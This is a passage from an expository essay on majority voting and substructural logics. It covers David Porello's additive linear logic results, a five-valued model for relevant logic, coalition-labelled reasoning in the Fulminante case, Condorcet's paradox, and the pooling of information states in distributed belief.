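With weakening, minimally inconsistent sets can also be arbitrarily large. For any number of unrelated simple propositions, the set containing all of them and the denial of their conjunction is minimally inconsistent. If each of n voters rejects a different member of such a set of n propositions, a group that accepts whatever n − 1 voters accept will accept the whole inconsistent set. Only unanimity guarantees consistency on every agenda.

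Contraction does not cause this problem, because it makes sequents smaller. In ALL with contraction, every derivable sequent has at most two propositions. A single proposition, such as A & ¬A, can now be inconsistent, but a majority can accept it only if each member of that majority is inconsistent. The earlier argument still applies to inconsistent pairs, so majority verdicts remain consistent.

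### A check with five values

In 2017 Porello extended the result to AR, the additive fragment of the relevant logic R, with the same counting argument. Contraction lowers the size of a sequent, and distribution, A & (B ⊕ C) ⊢ (A & B) ⊕ (A & C), has size two. This quick argument leaves a doubt, because a proof about additive propositions might use ⊗ or ⊸ in its intermediate steps, and the rules for these connectives raise the size. R has no simple calculus in which we can always avoid cut, so we can't easily rule out such proofs.

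A small model removes the doubt. It has five values, which we list from lowest to highest as ⊥, 1, 2, 4, ⊤. (Here ⊥ and ⊤ are just names for the lowest and highest values.) The value of A & B is the lower of the values of A and B, and the value of A ⊕ B is the higher. Fusion, ⊗, is multiplication, except that any product above 4 becomes ⊤, and anything fused with ⊥ gives ⊥:

| ⊗ | ⊥ | 1 | 2 | 4 | ⊤ |
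|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **⊥** | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| **1** | ⊥ | 1 | 2 | 4 | ⊤ |
| **2** | ⊥ | 2 | 4 | ⊤ | ⊤ |
| **4** | ⊥ | 4 | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ |
| **⊤** | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ |

Negation swaps ⊥ with ⊤ and 1 with 4, and leaves 2 as it is.

To test a sequent with one conclusion, we fuse the values of its premises and check whether the result is at most the value of the conclusion. If there is no conclusion, we compare the result with 4, the value of the multiplicative "false". A sequent holds in the model if it passes this test under every assignment of values to its atoms.

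The characteristic rules of R hold here. Contraction holds because fusing a value with itself never lowers it. Distribution holds because the values lie in a single line, where "lower of" distributes over "higher of". The negation rules hold because x ⊗ y is at most 4 exactly when x is at most ¬y, which we can confirm from the table. Weakening fails, as it should. If p and q both have the value 2, they fuse to 4, which is higher than the value of p, so p, q ⊢ p does not hold.

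The model is the second in an infinite family that Moraschini, Raftery and Wannenburg constructed from the powers of 2 in *Varieties of De Morgan monoids* (2018). De Morgan monoids are the algebraic structures that correspond to relevant logic, so whatever R proves holds in all of them. A companion paper with the same main title (2018) attributes this correspondence essentially to J. Michael Dunn and includes a proof that the De Morgan monoids that satisfy weakening are exactly the Boolean algebras, which correspond to classical logic.

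Now give every atom the value 2. The negation of 2 is 2, and the lower and higher of 2 and 2 are both 2, so every proposition that contains only ¬, & and ⊕ has the value 2. Two such propositions fuse to 4, which is low enough to allow inconsistency, as with A and ¬A. Three fuse to ⊤, which is too high, and adding more premises keeps the result at ⊤. So no collection of three or more additive propositions is inconsistent in R, even if proofs can use ⊗ or ⊸ in intermediate steps.

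The multiplicative verdict does not pass this check. When A and B have the value 2, A ⊗ B has the value 4 and ¬(A ⊗ B) has the value 1, so fusing A, B and ¬(A ⊗ B) gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. That value is low enough to allow an inconsistency, and we have already seen a proof of one.

The model also settles whether the result extends to uninorm fuzzy logics, which allow degrees of truth. Porello left this as a likely extension. Adding distribution and the axiom (A ⊸ B) ⊕ (B ⊸ A) to MALL can produce these logics. The axiom means, roughly, that of any two propositions, one is at least as true as the other. It holds in the model because any two of the five values are comparable, so majority verdicts on additive propositions stay consistent in these logics too.

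### Classical voters and an additive group

Voters such as the Justices in *Fulminante* can reason classically, as List and Pettit's theorem assumes, while only the majority's verdict is judged by the rules of ALL. Porello showed that if each classical "and" in that verdict is replaced with & and each "or" with ⊕, the result is always consistent in ALL.

The proof adds one step to the earlier one. If the verdict had an inconsistent part in ALL, that part would consist of two propositions, and some voter would accept both. Classical logic proves everything that ALL proves, so the two propositions would also be classically inconsistent, and so would that voter's judgments. The same argument works for a group that we judge by AR. It also works for intuitionistic voters, because by Glivenko's theorem the same finite sets are inconsistent in intuitionistic and classical logic.

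Judged by ALL, the verdict even meets all of List and Pettit's requirements. It is complete because the number of voters is odd and each of them answers every question. It is also deductively closed. Every entailment in ALL has one premise, so if the verdict entails a proposition D on the agenda, a single accepted proposition C entails D. Everyone who accepts C is a consistent classical reasoner with an answer to every question, and therefore accepts D, so D has a majority too. Majority rule treats all voters alike and all propositions alike, and nobody has to restrict the voters' opinions. The theorem still stands because it concerns groups judged by classical logic.

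The arrangement fails if we reverse it, so that the voters reason in ALL and we judge the group by classical logic. Every voter may then accept A, B and ¬(A & B), which are robustly consistent in ALL but classically inconsistent, and the group accepts all three unanimously. To avoid this, any set of formulas that is consistent in the voters' logic must also be consistent in the group's logic.

### Other voting rules

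The result depends on majority rule as well as on ALL. Consider a perverse rule for three voters, under which the group accepts a proposition if at most one of them does:

| | A | ¬A | A & B | ¬(A & B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Voter 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Number of votes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Group | no | yes | yes | no |

The group accepts ¬A and A & B, which are inconsistent in ALL because A & B entails A. Like majority rule, this minority rule treats all voters alike and all propositions alike, and it always accepts either a proposition or its negation, but never both. However, extra votes for a proposition can cause the group to reject it, which cannot happen under majority rule.

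Porello gives two other examples of rules that can produce inconsistent results. One ignores the votes and always returns the same answers, which may be A & B and ¬A. The other accepts whatever at least one person accepts, so it accepts both A and ¬A whenever two people disagree about A. Quota rules give consistent results in ALL as long as the quota exceeds half of the votes.

For rules like the minority rule, Porello finds that safety again depends on the agenda. If a rule treats all voters alike and all propositions alike, answers every question, and never accepts both a proposition and its negation, it is safe on agendas where each member of every inconsistent pair is equivalent to the other's negation. The pair ¬A and A & B fails this condition because A & B is stronger than A. If the rule may treat propositions differently but must decide each one only by the votes on it, safety requires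 every inconsistent pair to consist of a proposition and its exact negation.

ALL does escape one further theorem. Dietrich and List considered voters who are consistent but may leave questions open, and rules that treat acceptance and rejection alike. Under such a rule, if the people who accept C are exactly those who do not accept D, the group accepts exactly one of the two. Porello reports their result that only dictatorships among these rules always return consistent verdicts. Majority rule is a counterexample if we judge consistency by ALL. The 2017 paper claims that *every* rule of this kind is safe in ALL, which is too strong because the minority rule is also of this kind and is not safe.

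### The logic of bunched implications

Majority verdicts can be inconsistent even in a logic that blocks weakening in general and keeps the two kinds of connective apart. Porello found this in the additive part of the logic of bunched implications (BI), which has important uses in computer science and, like R, has the law of distribution.

The trouble comes from BI's additive conditional, which, unlike ⇝ in ALL, supports modus ponens. It is the conditional of intuitionistic logic, so A & B entails C exactly when A entails "if B then C", where & is BI's additive "and". The majority's verdict in Dietrich's example about the birth rate and immigration is therefore inconsistent in BI, though it is consistent in ALL.

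Like the calculus that Mints and Dunn devised for relevant logic, BI has two ways of combining premises, only one of which allows weakening. We can derive the consequent of an additive conditional only by combining the conditional with its antecedent in the way that allows weakening. So whether a majority verdict in BI is consistent depends on how we combine the propositions the group has accepted, and the votes alone don't determine which way is right. The same question arises for ALL and AR, where the result assumes that we combine verdicts by fusion.

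### Consistency in pairs

Since only pairs of propositions can be inconsistent in ALL, a collection is robustly consistent exactly when no two of its propositions are inconsistent with each other. Majority verdicts meet this standard because any two majorities share a voter. We could keep classical logic, require only that no two accepted propositions contradict each other, and get the same guarantee.

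The classical version guarantees more. Suppose a group votes on "the birth rate is too low, and if it is too low, more immigration is needed" as a single proposition, and separately on "more immigration is needed". Accepting the first and denying the second is classically inconsistent, so no classical voter does both, and majority rule cannot lead the group to do both. Yet the two judgments are consistent in ALL and in AR, because A & (A ⇝ B) does not entail B in either logic. Checking the group's verdict only for consistency in an additive logic therefore misses some conflicts that majority rule prevents anyway.

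Pairwise consistency is also only one level on a scale, since higher quotas rule out larger inconsistent sets, even in classical logic. ALL matches the level that a bare majority reaches, and we would need a further reason to think this level is enough for rationality.

Consistency in ALL is clearly not enough for a single believer. Someone who believes that it is Monday and that it is raining, but denies that it is Monday and raining, has made a mistake we would expect her to correct, yet her beliefs are consistent in ALL. Gwen, who believes each claim in her book but not the whole book, also has consistent beliefs in ALL if we write the conjunction of her claims with &. ALL does not distinguish the two cases, although Gwen's classical inconsistency takes 401 beliefs and the other takes three.

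Porello concedes that consistency in the additive fragment is weaker than classical consistency, and presents this weakening of collective rationality as the point of the proposal. On this view, an agent cannot hold inconsistent attitudes at the same time, so by the standard of classical logic many groups that vote by majority are not agents. Yet real groups do settle disagreements by majority, and Porello lists reasons to keep the practice. Majority rule is simple, and voters cannot manipulate it when its results are consistent. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is also more likely to be right than any one of them.

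These are good reasons for voting by majority, but they do not show that the verdicts are rational. A defender of ALL needs to show that the group can do something with its verdicts that a group with merely pairwise consistent classical judgments cannot.

### Reasoning from the verdicts

A classical reasoner who starts from A, B and ¬(A ∧ B) can derive anything, so the pairwise consistency of the judgments is of little use. Porello points out that a group can safely reason from its additive verdicts with all the rules of MALL, including the multiplicative ones. From A and B, the group can infer A ⊗ B, which does not conflict with ¬(A & B) because, without weakening, A ⊗ B does not entail A & B.

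Porello argues that the consequences of a consistent set are always consistent. Without contraction this is not true in general, since a single copy of A & ¬A is consistent in ALL but has both A and ¬A among its consequences. But the claim is correct for majority verdicts, and the five values can be used to prove it. If the group derived a contradiction using its verdicts three or more times in total, those uses would fuse to ⊤, which rules out a contradiction. If it used them only once or twice, some voter would accept all the propositions used, and that voter would be classically inconsistent. Because the model covers R, the proof holds even if the group uses contraction, which lets it use each verdict any number of times.

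This is a real advantage over classical logic, but it severely limits what the group can infer. The fusion of two additive propositions has the value 4, while any additive conclusion has the value 2, so no additive proposition follows from two or more verdicts used together. The group can reach A ⊗ B and other multiplicative conclusions, but it can never settle another question on its agenda by combining its answers. Whatever follows from a single verdict already has a majority. The group's reasoning is safe partly because it can't produce new conclusions of the kind the group votes on.

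To get further, the group can adopt a multiplicative rule. If T stands for a new trial, the Justices could adopt A ⊗ B ⊸ T and infer T from their verdicts on coercion and harm. But then they must not also vote on T. By their own answers, a majority of the Justices opposed a new trial, and A, B, A ⊗ B ⊸ T and ¬T are inconsistent:

```
A ⊢ A        B ⊢ B
-------------------   (⊗ on the right)
   A, B ⊢ A ⊗ B              T ⊢ T
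   ----------------------------------   (⊸ on the left)
         A, B, A ⊗ B ⊸ T ⊢ T
         ----------------------   (¬ on the left)
         A, B, A ⊗ B ⊸ T, ¬T ⊢
```

Porello acknowledges that arbitrary multiplicative rules can destroy consistency. To guarantee consistency, the group must ensure that its questions and rules together contain no minimally inconsistent set of more than two propositions. This condition is the median property, which the additive fragment had seemed to make unnecessary.

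### Conjoining the verdicts

A second objection concerns adjunction, the step from A and B to A & B, which relevant logicians commonly require of a reasoner's total view. If the group's beliefs obey it, the three voters' majority verdicts for A and for B commit the group to A & B. But a majority also accepted ¬(A & B), which contradicts A & B in every logic compared here. So the additive result protects the group from contradiction only if the group does not conjoin its beliefs in the ordinary way.

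Porello accepts that a group treated as a single agent must not combine its beliefs additively, because that would bring back the contradiction. Combining them multiplicatively doesn't cause this problem, so the group may go from believing A and believing B to believing A ⊗ B.

On its own, this reply looks like a rule introduced to avoid the problem. Kyburg also rejected the general step to a conjunction, but he could appeal to probability, since a conjunction may be much less probable than its parts. The same arithmetic applies to votes, where the share of voters who accept both A and B is at least the sum of the shares for A and for B, minus 1. In *Fulminante*, five of the nine Justices found coercion and five found harm, which guarantees only that at least one Justice found both. Four did, one short of a majority. A group that accepts whatever a majority accepts therefore has the same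 reason not to conjoin its verdicts as Fay has not to conjoin her beliefs about the tickets.

This supports refusing to infer A & B, if we read "A & B" as a proposition that needs its own majority. It leaves open what the group believes when it accepts A ⊗ B, and whether a court that has found both coercion and harm should act on it. Porello's answer depends on which majorities support each verdict.

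## One majority or several: how a group draws conclusions

In *Fulminante*, a majority of the Justices found that the confession was coerced and a majority found that its use was harmful, but no majority found both. Porello uses the two conjunctions to express the difference. A group accepts A & B when a single majority accepts both A and B. It accepts A ⊗ B when a majority accepts A and a majority accepts B, whether or not they are the same people.

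### Voters as premises

To turn this reading into a logic, Porello puts voters on the left of the turnstile. The three voters' verdicts on coercion (A) and harm (B) become:

```
{1, 2} ⊢ A
{1, 3} ⊢ B
{2, 3} ⊢ ¬(A & B)
```

Each line lists a winning coalition, the voters whose support made the group accept the proposition. The lines record one particular vote and are not laws of logic, but a proof can start from them. The group infers whatever we can prove from them.

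The right-hand rule for ⊗ joins the first two lines and keeps both coalitions:

```
{1, 2} ⊢ A        {1, 3} ⊢ B
------------------------------   (⊗ on the right)
   {1, 2}, {1, 3} ⊢ A ⊗ B
```

The group may therefore accept A ⊗ B, which does not conflict with ¬(A & B). The right-hand rule for & does not apply, because it requires the same premises in both proofs and the two coalitions differ. Weakening would remove the difference:

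```
{1, 2} ⊢ A                     {1, 3} ⊢ B
-------------- (weakening)     -------------- (weakening)
{1, 2, 3} ⊢ A                  {1, 2, 3} ⊢ B
----------------------------------------------- (& on the right)
              {1, 2, 3} ⊢ A & B
```

The group would then accept both A & B and its negation. But weakening has added voter 3 to the supporters of A and voter 2 to the supporters of B, although voter 3 rejected A and voter 2 rejected B. If the left side lists the people who accept a proposition, weakening makes the list false. Contraction does less harm. It would merge the two copies of voter 1 in the proof of A ⊗ B, hiding the fact that he belongs to both majorities.

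The rule for & is stricter than its intended reading. Suppose that, of five voters, 1 to 4 accept A and 2 to 5 accept B. Voters 2, 3 and 4 accept both, and they are a majority. But the recorded coalitions, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4, 5}, differ, so the rule does not apply, and the group accepts A & B only if it votes on it separately. We could repair this by also recording every smaller majority of supporters. The lines {2, 3, 4} ⊢ A and {2, 3, 4} ⊢ B are both true, and the rule gives {2, 3, 4} ⊢ A & B from them.

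The same reading works for "or". Porello's *Logics for Collective Reasoning* shows this with an abstract example, which we can illustrate with three detectives. One thinks the butler did it, one the gardener and one the cook. A majority accepts "the butler or the gardener", a majority denies that it was the butler, and a majority denies that it was the gardener. These verdicts are inconsistent in classical logic but consistent in linear logic if we write the disjunction with ⊕. So when a group accepts a disjunction with ⊕, a majority accepts the whole disjunction, but there may be no majority for either part. The group should not conclude that the gardener did it because the butler didn't, and the rules for ⊕ do not allow that inference.

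### Two versions of the legal rule

The "and" in the rule that coercion and harm together require a new trial (T) can be either conjunction:

| Version of the rule | The group can infer T when | With the three voters |
|---|---|---|
| A & B ⊸ T | one majority accepts both A and B | T does not follow |
| A ⊗ B ⊸ T | a majority accepts A and a majority accepts B | T follows |

The additive version agrees with the conclusion-based procedure and the multiplicative version with the premise-based one. Any two majorities share a voter, so with two premises the multiplicative version guarantees that someone accepts both. With three premises, there may be no one who accepts them all, as in the employees' vote on their pay rise.

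If the members vote on the rule and on T as well, Porello translates the rule as A & B ⇝ T, with the additive conditional. The group then accepts A, B, the rule and ¬T without contradiction, and it cannot infer T. Porello sees this as an improvement on the usual conclusion-based procedure, which critics fault for leaving some questions undecided and hiding the reasons for a decision. Here the group answers every question, and its reasons are visible.

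The record would puzzle Fulminante, though, because it would contain findings that the confession was coerced, that its use was harmful, and that these were not both true. No single majority accepted both, which explains the record, but this is a fact about the Justices, not the confession. Voter 1, in accepting "A and B", is describing what happened in the prison and at the trial. The coalition reading specifies when a group may accept A ⊗ B, but not what would have to be true of the confession for A ⊗ B to be true and A & B false.

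Neither version of the rule, taken alone, gives a verdict *against* a new trial, since each states only when there should be one. To infer ¬T from ¬(A & B), the group also needs the converse, T ⊸ A & B, which allows a new trial only if one majority accepts both premises. Someone might want to hold this together with the multiplicative version. But A ⊗ B ⊸ T and T ⊸ A & B together yield

A ⊗ B ⊸ A & B

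which is the step from two majorities to one that linear logic blocks by giving up weakening. From A and B the group would then infer A & B, which it has rejected. The contradiction also returns if the group uses the multiplicative version after voting against T. Classical logic has only one "and", so it cannot separate the two versions, and Porello argues that this is why the dilemma between the two voting procedures shows up there as an inconsistency.

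### Voting first and reasoning afterwards

In *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, Porello builds the multiplicative version into a procedure with two steps. The group first sorts its propositions into three lists:

- **Questions**, on which the members vote using their own classical reasoning. For the court these are A, B, A ∧ B and their negations.
- **Collective constraints**, which are rules for reasoning from the group's verdicts. Here there is one, A ⊗ B ⊸ T. Members do not use these rules when they form their own judgments.
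- **Conclusions**, on which nobody votes. Here they are T, ¬T and A ⊗ B.

The group first takes majority votes on the questions, translating "and" as &, and on the constraints. It then uses linear logic to infer what it can. If all three voters accept the constraint, the group ends up with A, B, ¬(A & B), A ⊗ B, the constraint and T, so there is a new trial.

Strictly speaking, T does not follow from everything the group accepts, because ¬(A & B) would go unused. Like Ann with her beliefs about the parcel and the piano, the group must be free to reason from only some of its verdicts.

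The procedure also lets the group use a verdict more than once, because it draws each conclusion separately from the full list. Suppose the court has another rule that a coerced confession disqualifies the informant as a witness. It can then use its finding of coercion both to order the trial and to disqualify the informant. That seems right, since relying on a finding does not use it up, but it brings contraction back into the group's reasoning.

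To keep the result consistent, Porello requires the questions and constraints together to have the median property. The court's lists meet this condition because T occurs only once, in the constraint, and any proof of a contradiction that used the constraint would need a second T to match it.

Because verdicts are reusable, however, the condition is not sufficient if we test consistency in linear logic. Suppose the court adopts as a single constraint "if the confession was coerced, there must be a new trial, and if its use was harmless, there must not", with & for "and":

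(A ⊸ T) & (¬B ⊸ ¬T)

If all the Justices find that the confession was coerced but harmless, they accept A and ¬B. In linear logic, these judgments are consistent with the constraint, because one copy of the constraint yields either half but not both. The condition is met, but the procedure still derives T from one half and ¬T from the other.

We can repair the condition by testing the questions, the constraints and the voters' judgments in R, which has contraction. Together, the constraint, A and ¬B then form a minimally inconsistent set of three, so the condition excludes them. In general, if the group's conclusions contradicted one another, we could trace them back to verdicts and constraints, remove repeated copies by contraction, and find an inconsistency among the propositions the group had voted for. The condition would reduce this to an inconsistent pair, and some voter would have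 accepted both. Porello remarks that contraction is harmless for majority voting and that relevant logic would let groups reason further, but leaves this for future work.

The members could vote on the constraints, as the Justices did in *Fulminante* when they disagreed about whether harm mattered and decided the question five to four. But the choice between A & B ⊸ T and A ⊗ B ⊸ T determines whether there is a new trial. Once the votes on coercion and harm are known, voters 2 and 3, who oppose a new trial, can block it by choosing the additive version, A & B ⊸ T. The group would therefore need to choose a version before voting on coercion and harm, and the logic gives no reason to prefer either.

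### Condorcet's paradox

In the paradox of voting described earlier, the coalitions are the same as in the court case:

```
{1, 2} ⊢ x > y
{1, 3} ⊢ y > z
{2, 3} ⊢ z > x
```

To get a contradiction, we also need transitivity, the principle that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z prefers x to z. Porello points out that it, too, has two versions. The multiplicative version, (x > y) ⊗ (y > z) ⊸ (x > z), lets the group combine the verdicts of {1, 2} and {1, 3} to conclude x > z, which contradicts the verdict of {2, 3}. The additive version, (x > y) & (y > z) ⊸ (x > z), applies only if a single majority holds both preferences. Only voter 1 holds both, so there is no contradiction.

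The additive version never gives the group a preference it did not already have. If the same majority prefers x to y and y to z, and its members have transitive preferences, then they also prefer x to z, so x beats z by majority vote.

It also leaves the cycle in place, so whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another. If the group has y and will pay a euro each time to exchange an option for one it prefers, it will move to x, then to z, then back to y, and will have spent three euros to return to its first option. Its preferences are consistent in the additive logic, but they do not determine what it should choose.

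The two-step procedure would break the cycle by voting on two of the pairs and inferring the third. But the result depends on which pair the group leaves out:

| Pairs on which the group votes | Inferred by multiplicative transitivity | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| x and y, y and z | x > z | x, y, z |
| y and z, z and x | y > x | y, z, x |
| z and x, x and y | z > y | z, x, y |

Each option comes first in one of the orders, so whoever decides which votes to hold decides the winner. In the court case, the law identifies coercion and harm as the premises and the new trial as the conclusion, but nothing similar distinguishes one pair of options from the others.

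### What coalitions believe, do and ought to do

In the court case, the Justices form beliefs about the confession, the law then places an obligation on the Court, and the Court fulfills it by acting. To represent all three, Porello extends linear logic with three operators. For a coalition C, we can write Bel_C A for "C believes that A", Do_C A for "C brings it about that A", and Ob_C A for "C is obliged that A". The duty to order a new trial is then Ob_C Do_C T. Porello's earlier paper, *Majoritarian Group Actions* (2015), covered only actions.

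The philosopher Christian List distinguishes three kinds of group attitude. Common attitudes are those that every member shares. Aggregate attitudes come from combining members' differing attitudes, for instance by a vote. Corporate attitudes belong to a group that is an agent in its own right. Porello's operators are mainly for aggregate attitudes, which require no shared goals or intentions. For example, a room might have three smoke sensors. If the alarm sounded only when all three detected smoke, it would stay silent until the smoke reached the last one, so it may be better to let two sensors trigger it.

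Each operator has a few principles of its own:

- **Belief.** No coalition believes a contradiction. A coalition that believes A believes that it believes A, and one that believes A & B believes A.
- **Action.** If a coalition brings it about that A, then A is the case. No coalition brings about a law of logic, which would have held whatever anyone did.
- **Obligation.** No coalition is obliged to bring about a contradiction, and whatever is obligatory is permitted.

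All three operators also share two principles for combining attitudes, which for belief are:

```
Bel_C A & Bel_C B ⊸ Bel_C (A & B)
Bel_C A ⊗ Bel_D B ⊸ Bel_C⊔D (A ⊗ B)
```

The additive principle requires the same coalition throughout. The multiplicative principle allows two coalitions, C and D, and joins them into C ⊔ D, which lists twice anyone who belongs to both. If a coalition believes something, no principle lets us infer that a larger coalition believes it too, for the same reason that weakening fails for lists of supporters.

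Classical versions of these logics have a single principle, that if coalition C believes A and coalition D believes B, their union believes "A and B". Among the three voters, the coalition {1, 2, 3} therefore believes "A and B", although two of its members deny it. Since {2, 3} believes "not (A and B)", combining the two beliefs makes {1, 2, 3} believe a contradiction, which the logic forbids.

Porello proves that the majority's verdicts are always consistent if the voters reason in the classical versions and we judge the majority by the additive parts of the new logics. The earlier proof for ALL extends to this case because no additive principle for the operators lets a sequent grow beyond two propositions. The logics use the intuitionistic form of linear logic, mainly for technical convenience, and add a negation that treats rejection and acceptance symmetrically. Porello also proves that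 the logics are sound and complete, so what can be proved in them is exactly what holds in the corresponding models.

A group treated as a single agent may combine its beliefs with ⊗ but not with &. This restriction seemed arbitrary before, but the labels on the operators explain it. With the labels, we can see that {1, 2} believes A and {1, 3} believes B, so the additive principle does not apply. If we credit both beliefs to the Court, the labels disappear. The Court must still not infer A & B, but only someone who remembers how each member voted can see why.

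Under the multiplicative rule, the duty to order a new trial falls on {1, 2} ⊔ {1, 3}. This coalition includes voters 2 and 3, who each believe there should be no new trial. Justice Kennedy was in this position and accepted the duty because his colleagues had settled the question of coercion.

A group is more constrained in what it can do than in what it can believe. A court can record A, B and ¬(A & B) together, but it cannot both order a new trial and refuse one. By the first principle for action, if one coalition brings about T and another brings about ¬T, then T and ¬T are both true. The group must therefore choose which version of the rule governs its actions, even if it can use both conjunctions for its beliefs.

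### Modus ponens and the group's own verdicts

Porello gives the example of a committee that votes on whether low salaries cause economic crises (L), whether salaries should rise if they do (L → S), and whether salaries should rise (S).

| | L | L → S | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 | no | yes | no |
| Voter 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If we write the conditional as L ⇝ S, the majority's verdict is consistent in ALL, but only because the group cannot apply modus ponens to the conditional. The group accepts L and L ⇝ S but rejects S, which is not a mistake by the standard of ALL. No member of the committee reasons this way, and we would correct anyone who did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the field aims to find procedures that preserve individual rationality at the collective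 level. ALL seems to keep the group consistent by letting it draw hardly any conclusions.

Porello makes a similar complaint about the median property, the restriction on agendas that keeps majorities consistent in classical logic. The restriction "basically amounts to disabling classical inferences", because a group may vote on a conjunction only if it does not also vote on the parts. ALL lets the group vote on both the conjunction and its parts, but blocks the inferences between them.

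Changing the logic cannot avoid this loss. The committee's verdict is inconsistent in every logic that has modus ponens and the usual negation rules, while each of the three voters' sets of judgments is consistent in every logic weaker than classical logic. A group that votes separately on a premise, a conditional and its consequent must therefore give up either modus ponens or the guarantee of consistency.

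Sometimes, though, the group should not apply modus ponens. Voter 2 denies L, that low salaries cause crises. In classical logic, that alone commits her to L → S, that if they do, salaries should rise, whatever she thinks about salaries. A vote for the conditional on that ground resembles Clara's belief that either it will not rain or the match is off, which she should give up if it rains. By accepting L, the committee has rejected voter 2's only ground for the conditional. Without her vote there is no majority for L → S, so the committee should not infer S. The additive conditional is the right one for a ballot that does not ask voters why they accept a conditional.

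This defence does not apply to the court. All three voters accept that coercion and harm together require a new trial, and they accept this as a rule of law, not because they deny its condition. Translating the rule as A & B ⇝ T leaves the group unable to apply it, even though every member endorses it for the right reason.

Porello answers that the group can recover the missing steps by reasoning multiplicatively. In the two-step procedure, the committee would vote on L as a question and on L ⊸ S as a constraint, and treat S as a conclusion. If voters 1 and 2 accept the constraint, the group infers that salaries should rise, although voters 2 and 3 oppose this. Modus ponens works again, but only because nobody has voted on S. Voter 2 would also have to understand that she was now endorsing a rule for a situation she does not believe is the actual one. Her classical vote for L → S did not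 show that she endorsed such a rule.

A group that reasons classically can do almost as much, since the premise-based procedure also leads it to a new trial without a contradiction. The multiplicative version adds only that the group can also vote on A ∧ B and keep the verdict ¬(A & B) alongside the others.

But the group can keep the verdict ¬(A & B) only if no rule about the trial depends on it. A constraint that took the group from ¬(A & B) to ¬T would conflict with the T inferred from A ⊗ B. So the Court's decision must not depend on the fact that no single majority could support both premises, even though that may be the Court's best reason to doubt the decision. That fact could still affect other questions, such as whether the Justices should hear further argument before they rule.

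## Groups that pool information instead of voting

Hearing further argument before a ruling differs from voting because the judges learn from one another. *Substructural logics for pooling information* (Punčochář and Sedlár, 2017) gives an everyday example. A visitor has to get to the train station. One friend tells her to take bus 25 to the Main Square and change there, but he has forgotten the number of the second bus. Another friend looks it up and tells her it is the 17. The visitor now knows the whole route, which neither friend knew alone. A vote would not have helped her, because her friends did not disagree.

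### Distributed knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, defined a group as having *distributed knowledge* of a proposition if someone who knew everything its members know would know it. Epistemic logic makes this precise with possible worlds. A person's information rules out some worlds and leaves others open, and she knows whatever is true in all the open ones. To pool several people's information, we intersect their sets of open worlds, keeping only the worlds that all of them leave open.

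For example, Hugo knows that if the bridge is closed, the train is cancelled. Iris knows that the bridge is closed.

| Bridge | Train | Hugo | Iris | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | cancelled | open | open | open |
| closed | running | ruled out | open | ruled out |
| not closed | cancelled | open | ruled out | ruled out |
| not closed | running | open | ruled out | ruled out |

Only one world is left, and in it the train is cancelled. Hugo and Iris therefore have distributed knowledge that the train is cancelled, although neither of them knows it.

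Distributed knowledge describes how things stood before the members of a group spoke, so it can differ from what they would know after talking to each other, as Ågotnes and Wáng (2016) show in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*. Suppose the members' combined information leaves only one possible world, and in that world the train is cancelled and Hugo does not know it. Then "the train is cancelled and Hugo does not know it" is distributed knowledge. Yet Hugo can never come to know it, because the second half becomes false as soon as he learns that the train is cancelled. Ågotnes and Wáng add a separate operator for what is true once the members have shared all their information.

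The intersection also leaves out how people share information. Suppose Hugo can rule out one world and Iris another, but the same sentences of epistemic logic are true in both. Then neither can tell the other which world they have ruled out, yet the intersection excludes both worlds. On a stricter definition, a group knows only what follows from the sentences its members know. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) compares 12 definitions, which differ, for instance, in whether people speak in turn or all at once. If each person shares a single sentence, the order makes no difference. *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (2026) develops a logic without the usual assumption that everyone shares information at the same time.

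### What intersection does to beliefs

When Iris and Hugo pool their information by intersecting their sets of worlds, they can only remove worlds, so whatever is true in all of Iris's worlds is still true in all the worlds that remain. This property, called monotonicity, is the counterpart of weakening.

If two people's sets have no world in common, the intersection is empty. Every proposition is true throughout an empty set, because the set contains no world where the proposition fails, so the group believes everything. This is called explosion. It can't arise for knowledge, because people know only truths, so the actual world belongs to every member's set. But beliefs can be false, so it can arise for them. If Hugo believes that the train is running and Iris believes that it is cancelled, together they believe every proposition, including those that have nothing to do with the train.

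Consistent people can therefore have an inconsistent distributed belief. Ågotnes and Wáng (2021) conclude in *Group Belief* that distributed belief is not really belief under the usual assumptions, which include that nobody believes a contradiction. Sedlár traces the problem to representing beliefs as sets of worlds, where only the empty set is inconsistent. Disputes about the train and about the weather both lead to the empty set, so the model cannot distinguish them.

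### Fusing information states

Punčochář and Sedlár replace sets of worlds with *information states*. A state is a body of information, such as a person's beliefs or the evidence produced at a trial, and it supports some propositions and not others. One state *extends* another if it supports everything the other supports. The state x + y supports exactly what x and y both support. The fusion x · y is the result of pooling x with y.

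We can write their clauses for the connectives with the symbols used for linear logic:

- x supports A & B if and only if x supports A and x supports B.
- x supports A ⊗ B if and only if x extends y · z for some state y that supports A and some state z that supports B.
- x supports A ⊸ B if and only if x · y supports B for every state y that supports A.

If Hugo's state supports "bridge closed ⊸ train cancelled" and Iris's supports "bridge closed", then by the last clause the fusion of their states, his with hers, supports "train cancelled". The clauses also distinguish the two conjunctions. If x supports A and y supports B, then x · y supports A ⊗ B, but it may not support A or B individually, so it need not support A & B.

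Fusion has to meet only a few conditions. It distributes over common content, so x · (y + z) is the same state as (x · y) + (x · z), and likewise on the other side. There is a "logical" state 1, which supports every valid formula, and 1 · x is always x. There is also a trivial state 0, which supports everything, and 0 · x is always 0. Punčochář and Sedlár deliberately leave out four properties that intersection has, and they give a case against each:

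- **Monotonicity:** x · y extends x. Ann believes that her boyfriend David is honest. Bob tells her that David had an affair with Cathy, and she gives up that belief. If pooling were monotonic, she would believe both that David is honest and that he had the affair.
- **Explosion:** if x and y are incompatible, x · y supports everything. Ann believes that she has free will and that free will is incompatible with determinism. Bob persuades her that the physical world is deterministic, and she keeps her other beliefs. Her beliefs are now inconsistent, but she does not believe everything.
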